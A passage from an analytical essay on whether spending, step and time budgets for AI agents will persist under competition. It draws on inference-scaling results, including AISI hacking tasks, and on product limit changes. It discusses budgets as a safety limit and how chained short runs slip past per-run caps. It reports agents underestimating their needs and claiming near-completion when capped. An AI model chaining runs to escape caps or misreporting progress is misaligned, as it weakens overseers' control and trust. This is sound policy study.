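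"Whenever" is too strong, even if firms ignore accidents. In the example, loosening the cap adds $800 in running costs and each job brings in $200, so the looser cap has to yield more than four extra jobs to be profitable. If it yielded three, the firm would lose $200 by loosening and would keep the tight cap. Returns probably also shrink as the cap rises. After the first extra $800 has yielded 15 jobs, a second $800 might yield only two, and the firm wouldn't raise the cap again.

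The argument for loosening implies that budgets will rise until another dollar of running no longer pays for itself, not that they will disappear. Thrifty buyers would have set them at roughly that level from the start. The two sides disagree about whether that ceiling is low enough to prevent much harm, and whether it will stay there as models learn to make good use of longer runs. Both questions depend on how many more jobs agents finish with a larger budget.

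### What would count against each side

The case for loosening would be weakened if customers stayed for a year or so with a seller whose cap often stopped runs that would have succeeded, while a rival sold a similar agent without a cap. Those customers would have to lose more from the stopped runs than the cap saved them, since both sides expect people to keep caps that save money. If the law required the cap, the result could show that budgets can survive, but not that they survive competition.

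The case for lasting budgets would be weaker if buyers who say they want predictable bills left their caps off, or raised them as soon as a new model could use the extra time. A higher dollar cap would not be enough to show that budgets had loosened, because the jobs might also have grown, and an unchanged cap could allow more computation if tokens had become cheaper. Better evidence would be the share of runs that reach their cap on comparable jobs, and how many of those runs succeed when allowed to continue. If agents stopped reaching their caps, that would support Drexler's side if greater efficiency meant the caps limited capability less, and the other side if owners had kept raising the caps to rescue jobs that were close to finishing.

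## How much capability a tight budget costs

Suppose an agent gets 100 jobs, with plenty of money for each, and its owner records how much it spends to finish each one. If she plots the number of jobs finished against spending per job, the curve climbs quickly as the agent finishes the easy jobs, then flattens once only jobs it can't do are left. A spending cap set where the curve is flat loses her no finished jobs and saves the money that hopeless runs would have used, but if she sets it where the curve is still climbing, a rival with a slightly looser cap finishes more work.

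A seller's loss therefore depends on the slope of the curve at the cap, not on the size of the cap. Several groups have measured parts of this curve by varying the budget while keeping the model the same. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that success on its security tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles.

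On a curve of that shape, how far an owner raises the cap depends on what each finished job is worth. Suppose a firm earns $200 per finished job, its agents finish 60 jobs out of 100 with a $10 cap, and each doubling of the cap finishes five more. Going from $10 to $20 brings in $1,000 and costs at most $400, since only the 40 unfinished jobs use the extra money. Going to $40 brings in another $1,000 for at most $700. A third doubling would also bring in $1,000, but the 25 jobs that still failed would add $1,000 in costs on their own, so the firm stops at $40. If it were held to $10, it would finish ten fewer jobs, losing $2,000 in revenue and saving roughly $1,000 in running costs.

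If each job were worth $2,000 and the curve kept rising, the firm would profit from every doubling of the cap up to $2,560, at which point all 100 jobs would be done.

### Break-ins at different budgets

AISI and the security company Irregular each ran a set of private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns of the agent's loop. To keep long runs going, AISI's software shortened the agent's record as it grew. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Older models benefited much less from the increase than models released since November 2025.

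At the 50-million-token limit, these long attempts cost AISI about $10 each on average and always less than $60. A $60 cap would not have stopped any of them, and an owner with valuable jobs would have little reason to save the money.

AISI warns that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates, and that it could not tell how much the model contributed and how much the software around it did. The results also cover only security work.

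A larger budget also lets agents do longer jobs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the strongest models' time horizon at 80% success on these tasks is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grows sevenfold for twenty times the tokens, or by a little over half with each doubling of the budget. Both figures are uncertain. The longest task that AISI has described in this suite takes a person 12 hours, which would make the 14-hour figure an extrapolation. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks under the 2.5-million cap, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon.

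If the budget runs out before a single long job is finished, all the value of the work can be lost. AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A cap of 25 million would have let agents get partway in, but that would have been worthless to a customer who needed the whole job done.

### The same test on maths, software and medicine

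In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to five other sets of tasks. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all with the same surrounding software, and gave each model ten attempts at every task. The model could submit again up to 999 times in every attempt, but in only half the attempts was it told whether each answer was right.

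The table compares success at the largest budget evaluators typically use with success at the larger budget McFadyen and colleagues allowed. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
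| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, performance improved about as much on TerminalBench as on FrontierMath. TerminalBench results look nearly flat because the budget grew by only 37%. These averages are rough because models differed widely and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems.

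Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely improve beyond 16 million tokens, but that is already a generous budget. Extra tokens help programming work much more when the budget is smaller. AISI reports that raising it from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software sets by about 25%. The sample limit in Docker's manual is 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the lower figure.

Judging by how runs ended, the cap was tighter on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro. When models learned whether their answers were right, the 30-million-token cap stopped only 0.3% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, the 10-million-token cap stopped 13%. Most of the other failures on both benchmarks ended when the software stopped the model for submitting essentially the same answer three times in a row. More tokens would probably not have helped in many of those runs.

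McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right, so their curves can't fall even when a longer run ends in a worse answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most sets. On HealthBench, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A customer receives only the agent's final answer, and a tighter cap might even improve that answer for this kind of work.

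An owner can also spend the same money on several short attempts. With 10 million tokens for a TerminalBench job, one long attempt succeeded 66% of the time, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 72% of the time. A tight cap on each run may therefore do little harm if something such as automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked. But the advantage of short attempts shrinks with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, so a per-run cap that suited its predecessors would have lowered its scores.

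A better model can make up for a smaller budget. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to match the original. It also finds that longer runs stop helping at some point in every generation of models, and that larger models get more out of each token on long tasks. So a seller with a weaker model can make up for some of its disadvantage by letting the model run longer, though this helps least on long jobs. Sellers that are slightly behind may have the most to gain from loosening their caps.

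### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

The most expensive test was also in mathematics. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom. It tested five models on 68 conjectures from the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, none of which anybody had settled by August. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing the problems, picked these for their difficulty and interest. An agent had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. For each attempt it had $300 and 72 hours of working time, and it could look up how much of its allowance was left.

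A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and one for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models settled none. Astra's failed attempts ended when they had spent their budget, well before the time limit.

A billing mistake let Astra spend well past its limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch metered it at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really spent $545 to $572. After passing the true $300 mark, Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score. Nearly doubling the budget thus raised the count from two to three, with everything else unchanged. One additional conjecture is little evidence of how capability grows with budget. Astra was also pacing itself by the faulty meter, which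 showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have hurried if it had known.

Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, mostly with bigger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the total as five conjectures settled for over $220,000, against about $20,000 for the benchmark run. (That second figure matches 68 attempts at the intended $300. At Astra's real prices the failed attempts alone came to more than $35,000.)

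These figures don't show that eleven times the money buys two and a half times the results, because Epoch also varied the agent's setup, tried some conjectures more often than others, and spent part of the money solving the same ones again. Another 172 attempts, on 56 conjectures, produced no solutions. The solutions to the three additional conjectures each cost at least $363, so the $300 cap would have blocked them. But luck mattered too, because two of those conjectures were each solved in only one of three attempts.

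Astra settled the original two conjectures in all ten of its attempts, at a cost of between $47 and $271 per attempt. A $200 cap would have stopped four of those attempts, and a $100 cap would have stopped eight. So even when an agent can reliably solve a problem, the cost varies so much that a cap near the average stops many runs that would have succeeded.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Those solutions were produced outside Epoch's protocol, so they don't separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a better model.

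### Agents that misjudge their budgets

A bigger budget helps little if an agent uses it badly. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research task of raising a smaller model's test scores by retraining it and rewriting the software around it. When the budget for training and testing doubled from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of four comparisons, but two of those gains were under three points. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored six points lower.

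Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain much of this. No run used up its allowance, so the experiment can't show how much capability a tight budget takes away. It does show that agents with money left don't necessarily find a good use for it. GPT-6 Sol finished its five research jobs after spending $162 of the $2,500 available.

Agents also predict poorly how much budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on four kinds of task, from box-pushing puzzles to software repairs. They then replayed each run, asking the model at every step to estimate how much more it would need, as a range, or to say that the task had become impossible. In all 20 model-task pairings, the models guessed too low more often than too high. On software repairs, the stated range contained the true figure 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. In runs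 that eventually failed, the models mostly still called the task feasible after using 60% of the budget, and reported that it was impossible only in the last fifth.

An agent like this will ask for too little at the start, hit its cap, and then report that it is nearly done. A person deciding whether to renew the budget shouldn't put much weight on that report.

The warnings still have some value. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the saving outweighs the loss depends on the price of a run. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 runs fail, each failed run costs $10, and each lost job costs $200. Early stopping would then save at most $256 and lose at least $320. If each failed run cost $100, early stopping would save money even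 with the smallest token saving and the largest drop in success. Cheaper tokens therefore give buyers less financial reason to stop runs early.

Agents also struggle to divide a budget between jobs. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once, with a shared budget of either 20% or 80% of what each model used without a limit. They had already tested the models on each problem separately, so they could work out which division of the budget would have solved the most problems. That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other.

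Nobody could match the ideal in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which problems will be solved. Dividing the allowance equally among the problems is a fairer comparison. With the larger allowance and no tools, this equal split beat three of the six models. However, the test favoured the equal split by counting a problem as solved if any of several practice attempts had succeeded within that problem's share.

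The reasons for failure changed with the size of the budget. Under the 20% allowance, when models missed a problem they could solve, it was most often because they had spent the money on others. Under the 80% allowance, they more often stopped after partial progress, which a higher cap would not fix.

Training and better software can both get more out of the same budget. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge feasibility correctly about 90% of the time, up from 26%, although its estimated ranges still missed the actual amount needed more often than not. In one RSIGym run, an agent rewrote the software around a fixed model so that the model checked its work before finishing and continued when its output was cut off. The model's score on command-line tasks rose from 30% to 41%. Meng and colleagues don't say whether the improved version used more tokens per task. If it did, some of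 the gain came from a larger budget.

### What an unchanged cap buys two years later

Falling prices reduce the capability lost to a tight budget, even if the seller does nothing. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a $10 cap would buy 25 to 100 times as much after two years, so a job that costs $250 today would fit under the cap.

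The cost of solving a task can fall faster on long jobs than on typical work. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) states that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Claude Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, and 40% less on typical work. The same budget would therefore solve about 4.5 times as many tasks on the benchmark and about 1.7 times as many on typical work. The figures come from the seller, and the larger one concerns a single benchmark, so they may not hold elsewhere.

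A cap that stops a third of an agent's jobs this year may stop almost none of the same jobs next year, so the owner has no need to raise it. People who expect budgets to last can fairly say that the loss of capability on those jobs shrinks without any change to the cap.

The same arithmetic weakens the cap as a limit on what the agent can do. AISI estimates that twenty times as many tokens took agents from two-hour security tasks to fourteen-hour ones. If a 25-fold fall in price came entirely from cheaper tokens, an unchanged dollar cap would buy enough tokens for that whole increase. To keep a $10 cap as restrictive as it was at the start, the owner would have to cut it to between 10 and 40 cents after two years. The desire to save money gives her no reason to make that cut, and competition discourages it.

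Falling prices don't change how much an agent can do under a token cap, but improving models do. McFadyen and colleagues examined six sets of tasks and found that on four of them, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. The 2.5-million-token cap under which models solved AISI's longest hacking tasks had restricted earlier models much more.

### The rising cost of the longest jobs

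The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether agents' work will keep getting cheaper, since their costs may climb steeply as jobs get longer. If they do, buyers would keep runs short to save money, and competition would do little to loosen budgets.

His analysis of METR's data helps explain why. Ord suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing for each hour of a task, measured in human time. With a 50% time horizon of h hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

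P = 2^(−t/h)

and it needs 2^(t/h) attempts, on average, to succeed once. If h is four hours, a four-hour job takes two attempts and a sixteen-hour job takes sixteen. When each attempt costs an amount proportional to the length of the job, the longer job costs 32 times as much, although it is only four times as long. Gus Hamilton later found that a chance of failure which falls as the task goes on fits the data about equally well. In that version t/h is raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.7, the sixteen-hour job needs about six attempts and costs about 12 times as much as the four-hour one.

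Astra's two successes on the Erdős problems cost under $250 each, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at around $10,000 after counting the 66 failures.

AISI's evidence on successful runs is less discouraging. Across its own tasks and METR's, the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew as the time a human would need, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A job ten times as long would then need between five and ten times the tokens, so token use would at worst grow in proportion to human time. But AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That growth would be much steeper, since tokens increase about a thousandfold between a minute and an hour, while time increases only 60-fold. Until AISI publishes its full analysis, it remains uncertain how fast token use grows on long jobs,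 even when they succeed.

Better models change Ord's calculation quickly. If the horizon doubles from four hours to eight, the sixteen-hour job takes four attempts instead of sixteen, and costs a quarter as much even if token prices stay the same. A given job can therefore keep getting cheaper while the longest job agents can manage stays expensive. A steady or falling cap would suit customers who keep buying the same work, but not those who move on to longer jobs.

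People must also spend time checking the results of retries, unless software can detect success. At $100 an hour, fifteen minutes of checking costs $25, more than twice AISI's average cost per run.

### Which work suffers most

A tight budget reduces capability least when an agent gets no sign of whether it is on the right track. In the medical conversations, the clearest case, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and many later answers were worse than earlier ones. The loss is also small in routine programming, once the cap is high enough for most runs to finish or start repeating themselves, and in jobs that can be split into short attempts, with automatic tests to pick the best one.

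A tight budget reduces capability most on tasks where the agent can test an idea, see it fail and try another. AISI suggests that this is why agents improve so much with more computing on code, security and mathematics. The loss grows with the length of the job, because an agent stopped 90% of the way through a proof or a break-in may have no usable result. It also grows with the value of the result. A mathematician who wants one of the Erdős conjectures settled has little reason to stop at $300 when another $105 might settle it.

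In security work, extra spending may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents at fixed levels of spending and found that attack and defence respond differently, with attackers improving as they spent more. If a company caps its own agents to keep them from doing damage, an intruder with no cap can still get better results by spending more.

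## What has happened to limits in agent products

Since 2025, makers of coding agents have mostly raised or dropped limits on how many steps an agent takes and how long it works, while spending limits have become more common. These changes offer a rough test of the two predictions, and each has some support. The looser step and time limits fit the prediction that competition will raise or remove any ceiling that interrupts useful work. The growth in spending limits fits the prediction that thrifty buyers will keep ceilings in place and ask for more of them.

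### Cursor's 25 actions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once stopped the agent after 10 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. A notice quoted by users in the Cursor forum thread *Default stop the agent after 10 tool calls* described the agent as experimental and invited users to write in if they wanted a higher limit. In another thread, *Get rid of agent limit*, users note that the limit has risen to 25 and ask Cursor to remove it. One of them repeatedly told the agent that the limit had been lifted, but this had no effect.

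The 25-call limit also appears in Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, the release notes for version 0.46. When the agent reached the limit, the user could press "continue", and the next 25 calls counted as a new request.

At the time, Cursor's $20 monthly plan included 500 requests, and each use of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. Because the agent stopped after every 25 tool calls, a job of 200 calls took eight rounds, or 16 requests with Sonnet, so the plan covered 31 such jobs a month. Without the stops, each job would have used two requests, and the plan would have covered 250. One effect of the limit was that customers paid more for longer runs.

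In June 2025 Cursor replaced its monthly requests with an allowance of computing. In *Cursor*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that new models can use more tokens on long tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. Subscribers to the new plan could run 200 tool calls before the agent stopped, while the limit stayed at 25 for team customers and people still on the old plan. According to a post in *Increase the 25 tool calls limit*, apparently by Dan Perks of Cursor, the limits differ because extra calls on the new plan use up more of the customer's own allowance.

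Cursor was selling the same agent with two limits at once, so the difference can't be due to better models. Customers got the higher limit when they paid for the extra steps themselves. Max Mode, a setting that lets the model take in more text, also allowed 200 calls, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to Continue When 25 Tool Call Limit is Reached*. Cursor charges for that mode by the token too, a change it announced in *Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit*.

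In the same thread, one user complained of having to "babysit" the agent, and another pointed out that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, let users choose their own limit. Someone defended the stop, arguing that results from earlier calls pile up and can confuse the model. Someone also joked about building a second Cursor to press the button, and someone then warned that whoever automated it would complain that Cursor "charged and never stopped".

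By November 2026, Cursor's manual stated, without giving a reason, that the agent could make any number of tool calls during a task. It also described a command that keeps the agent working towards a goal until the goal is complete, and another that wakes the agent repeatedly.

This case supports the view that budgets will loosen. The limit interrupted agents that were working, customers complained and mentioned a competitor, and Cursor raised the limit and eventually removed it. But the large increase came with a plan that charged for the extra work, so a spending limit replaced the step limit. Users no longer had to press "continue" every 25 actions. That click was weak oversight, particularly from users who wanted software to do it for them, but it required somebody to be at the keyboard.

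### How long people leave agents alone

Replit sells an agent that builds apps, and it advertises how long the agent can work. The newsletter AI News reports 2 minutes of continuous work for the first version, 20 for the second and 200 for the third. Replit (2025) also gives a maximum of 200 minutes in its release notes. Like Anthropic's claim of more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are a seller's claims about what its product can do, and we can't infer from them how long customers let it run.

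In *Replit is listening*, a thread on the company's forum, a user refuses to use the most autonomous setting because it could run for 200 minutes while the user could neither see nor control the cost. The same user had just paid a few dollars for a run of about eight minutes, so 200 minutes at that rate would have cost 25 times as much. This is the kind of buyer Drexler's side has in mind. But this user objected to the unknown bill, and a dollar cap would have solved that without any limit on time.

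Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code is better evidence of what people do, since it covers all interactive use of the product. Only the longest turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) had grown, and they grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile later dipped to about 42 minutes, possibly because the user base doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

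More experienced users also let Claude act without any manual approval more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. This compares newer users with more experienced ones, so it doesn't show that the share doubled over time for everybody. Some heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that share is similar for both groups, people cut short about one turn in a hundred for roughly the reasons someone would set a budget, though they can do this only while they are watching.

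Anthropic knows much less about agents that its customers build. It examined 998,481 tool calls from these agents and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. It calls this an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and tended to report human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not group the calls by run, so it doesn't know how long the runs lasted. They probably include jobs that people leave running overnight.

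In a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, though those hours could consist of many short turns. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) reports that the company also opened its "auto mode", which approves actions on the user's behalf, to Pro subscribers in May 2026.

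### Flat fees and all-night agents

A month after Cursor changed its plan, Anthropic announced a tighter limit. Claude subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, and some ran the agent day and night. Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. It also told the technology site VentureBeat that people were sharing accounts and reselling access.

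From 28 August 2025, subscribers had a weekly limit on top of the existing one, which reset every five hours. Stark Insider (2025), a small news site, puts the weekly allowance for the heaviest users at roughly 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet. A week has 168 hours, so on ordinary use one agent running nonstop would stay within the limit, and a customer would have to run two or three at once to reach it.

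Customers who did reach the limit could buy more usage at Anthropic's per-token prices. Anthropic called round-the-clock use "remarkable", said it wanted to enable such use, and promised other options for long-running work. It objected to supplying that work for a flat fee.

GitHub, which hosts software projects and sells the Copilot agent, learned the same thing a year later. In July 2025 it began charging a single request for each Copilot session, however many files the agent changed and however hard the job was (GitHub, 2025). By April 2026 a handful of requests commonly cost GitHub more than the customer's monthly fee. It stopped accepting new individual subscribers, removed Anthropic's most expensive models from its $10 plan, and tightened its limits on tokens per session and per week. It had introduced the weekly limit shortly before because of long runs with several agents working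 in parallel.

On 1 June, Copilot switched to charging for tokens. GitHub (2026) explained that before then, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same. The $10 plan now includes $10 of usage at list prices, about what AISI paid on average for a 50-million-token hacking attempt. Customers who use this up have to buy more or stop, whereas those who ran out of requests under the old system could continue with a cheaper model.

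This is a tighter limit on money than the old plan, but GitHub promised that limits on usage would loosen once the new billing began. The seller's incentives explain both changes. Every extra hour an agent runs costs the seller money under a flat fee but brings in revenue under token billing, so the seller now has reason to want longer runs. Sellers imposed the strict quotas of 2025 and early 2026 to stop losing money, and token billing removes that motive, so those quotas are weak evidence about whether budgets can survive competition. Under token billing, it is mainly the customer who has a reason to keep spending down.

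The new plans also let a business pool its allowance. A firm with 100 employees on the $19 plan has $1,900 a month to share among them, and unless it limits each user's spending, one employee can fund a very long run with whatever colleagues don't use. Gwern's argument about fixed and flexible allowances implied something similar, that a cap on total spending could outlast the cap on each job.

### Uber's bill

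In the first months of 2026, Uber urged its engineers to use coding agents as much as possible and ranked the engineers by usage. Fortune (2026) cites reports that the company spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the spending to more useful features for customers.

The allowance was a plan in the accounts. It wasn't a budget as defined here, because Uber's agents went on running after the money was gone. What Uber did next could have cut any of three things, since the total bill is

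N × T × p

where N is the number of runs, T the average number of tokens in a run, and p the average price of a token.

By June, Uber let each employee spend up to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). That caps the product of all three for one person and lets the employee decide how to divide it. The limit comes to $75 a day over 20 working days, enough for seven of AISI's long attempts each day. An employee could instead put the whole $1,500 into one run, and somebody who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month.

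Uber also tried to lower the price of using AI. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an August post by Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga. He wrote that Uber had expanded its use of caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed at a lower price. It had also changed the default model in its tools, tested new models for efficiency, and started showing engineers their hourly spending. He also reported that four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools and that the cost per token had fallen.

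Naga wrote that costs had gone down without Uber restricting access, which is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 cap unless few employees reach it. He did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If he meant that the total bill had fallen with four times as many users, average spending per user had dropped by more than three quarters. Cheaper tokens and an influx of light users could explain that drop even if no run got shorter. He does not list a smaller allowance for each run among the changes.

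Uber certainly cut the price per token, and it capped each person's monthly total. With four times the users, the number of runs probably rose. Other companies may have responded differently. Rogelberg writes that many have backed away from rewarding employees for heavy use, but she also cites a brief from the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Five and a half times the tokens at half the price makes a bill 2.75 times as large. Buyers in general seem to have spent more than they saved on additional work.

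### Caps that the user sets

A month after Copilot's new billing began, GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) announced a spending cap for single sessions. The cap covers all work done in the session, including work by other agents that the first one starts. If a person is present when the agent reaches the cap, Copilot offers to raise it and continue from the same point. An unattended job ends. GitHub recommends the cap for unattended automated work, which would include the developer's overnight migration.

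The timing supports the view that customers will keep budgets on agents to save money. When each session cost one request regardless of length, customers had little financial reason to cut it short. They had a reason once they paid for tokens, and GitHub soon gave them a way to cap a session. But the cap is optional, and a user at the keyboard can raise it in a moment.

UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, has let customers limit an agent's steps since December 2025, according to its *Agents release notes* (2025). Customers can set the maximum number of times an agent goes round its loop, from 1 to 100, to control cost and running time and to stop endless loops. A firm that automates the same office procedure every day probably knows roughly how many steps it should take, so a low limit would rarely stop useful work. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also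 has run limits, and a developer whose agent hits one can start it again with a bigger budget.

The table sets the main changes in order. Replit's figures are its claimed maximum run lengths.

| Date | Product | Kind of limit | Old value | New value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before version 0.46 | Cursor | Tool calls before a stop | 10 | 25 | None found; the 10 was for an "experimental" agent |
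| Mid-2025 | Cursor, new Pro plan | Tool calls before a stop | 25 | 200 | Extra calls use the customer's own allowance |
| August 2025 | Claude subscriptions | Weekly use | None | Weekly limit, with a separate one for Opus 4 | Nonstop use, shared accounts and resale |
| September 2025 | Replit Agent | Length of run | 20 minutes | 200 minutes | Larger projects |
| December 2025 | UiPath agents | Passes through the loop | No user setting | User can set 1 to 100 | Cost, running time and endless loops |
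| April 2026 | Copilot individual plans | Tokens per session and per week | Not given | Tighter | Long parallel runs cost more than the plans earned |
| By June 2026 | Coding tools at Uber | Spending per employee on each tool | Not given | $1,500 a month | Overspending |
| June 2026 | Copilot, all plans | Monthly use | Number of requests | Dollar credits spent by the token | Short and long jobs cost customers the same |
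| July 2026 | Copilot command line | Spending per session | No user setting | Optional cap | Nobody may be watching automated jobs |
| By November 2026 | Cursor | Tool calls in a task | 200 on the new Pro plan | None | None given |

### Looser on steps, stricter on money

On this evidence, limits on steps and time tend to loosen, while limits on money persist or tighten. UiPath's setting is an exception, but the customer chooses the number, partly to save money. Time limits that stop only hopeless runs can also last, because a rival could hardly win customers by letting stuck agents run longer. In November 2026, GitHub was still ending Copilot sessions after an hour if they got stuck while running on its own automation service.

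The two kinds of limit also differ in whether they apply to single runs. Cursor's limit of 25 calls applied to each run and brought a person back to it. Most of the money limits cover a week or a month of somebody's use, however many runs that includes, and the caps on single sessions are optional. The bill is the same whether $1,500 goes on one run or on 500, but the difference matters for safety because a single run could do $1,500 worth of work before anybody looked at it. Limits on the total bill have survived best, and Drexler's side needs more than that if budgets are to serve as a safeguard.

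There hasn't yet been a clean test of whether money limits can survive competition. A clean test would need two sellers with similar agents and prices, one of which imposed a dollar cap that often stopped useful runs. Cursor changed its price and its step limit at the same time. If GitHub kept its promise, its tightest quotas lasted only until it could charge for the extra use.

Changes in a product's settings are also poor evidence of how customers use them. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but experienced users turn that off in more than 40% of sessions. Customers may likewise leave Copilot's new cap unset, and GitHub didn't say in its announcement how many sessions reach it.

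Anthropic said it expected its weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, but that estimate doesn't show how many runs the limits stop. Suppose 50 subscribers in 1,000 hit the limit once a week, and it stops one run each time. If those 50 start 20 runs a week each and the other 950 start ten each, the limit stops 50 runs out of 10,500, or about one in 200. But if each of the 50 tries to keep three agents running all week, each would need 504 hours, which is more than the top of the reported range. The limit then stops all of their runs, and these are the runs that a safety budget would most need to cover.

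## Whether a chain of short runs is still bounded

An agent with a ten-minute limit on each run can stop, start again an hour later, read its notes and continue, and it can do this for months. Several companies now sell agents that work this way.

### How an agent sleeps and wakes

Suppose the developer has moved her tests to the new library and wants an agent to keep them passing. At 2 am a colleague in another time zone changes some code and breaks one. Anthropic's guide to always-on agents, published on 13 November 2026, describes how such a system responds. The testing service sends a message to an inbox, usually a table in a database. A background program picks up the message and starts a session, which is a transcript of messages and tool calls. The agent fixes the fault, saves a note of what it did and goes back to sleep. Timers can also wake it. The agent is asleep most of the time,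 but the cycle "repeats indefinitely".

Developers have to split very long jobs in some way like this. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that a 24-hour run won't fit in the context window of any planned model, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Models also get worse as the window fills. Each new session starts with no memory of the last, so the agent has to leave notes for the next one.

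An agent costs almost nothing while it sleeps. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* describes servers on which a sleeping agent uses no computing, and if 10,000 agents each work 1% of the time, only about 100 are working at any moment. People who expect budgets to last rely on buyers' dislike of large bills, but an agent that mostly sleeps may never produce a large bill, so its owner has little financial reason to switch it off.

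Some jobs take weeks only because the agent has to wait for other people. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Kiran Prakash of the consultancy Thoughtworks describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The agent works in short bursts, so a ten-minute cap on each burst might never stop it.

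In coding, software now starts the next run instead of a person. In 2025 Geoffrey Huntley described a loop that restarted an agent with the same goal whenever it stopped. By spring 2026, the main coding agents had built-in commands for this, according to PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026). The article quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying, "I don't prompt Claude anymore. I have loops running that prompt Claude."

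### Eleven days on Bun

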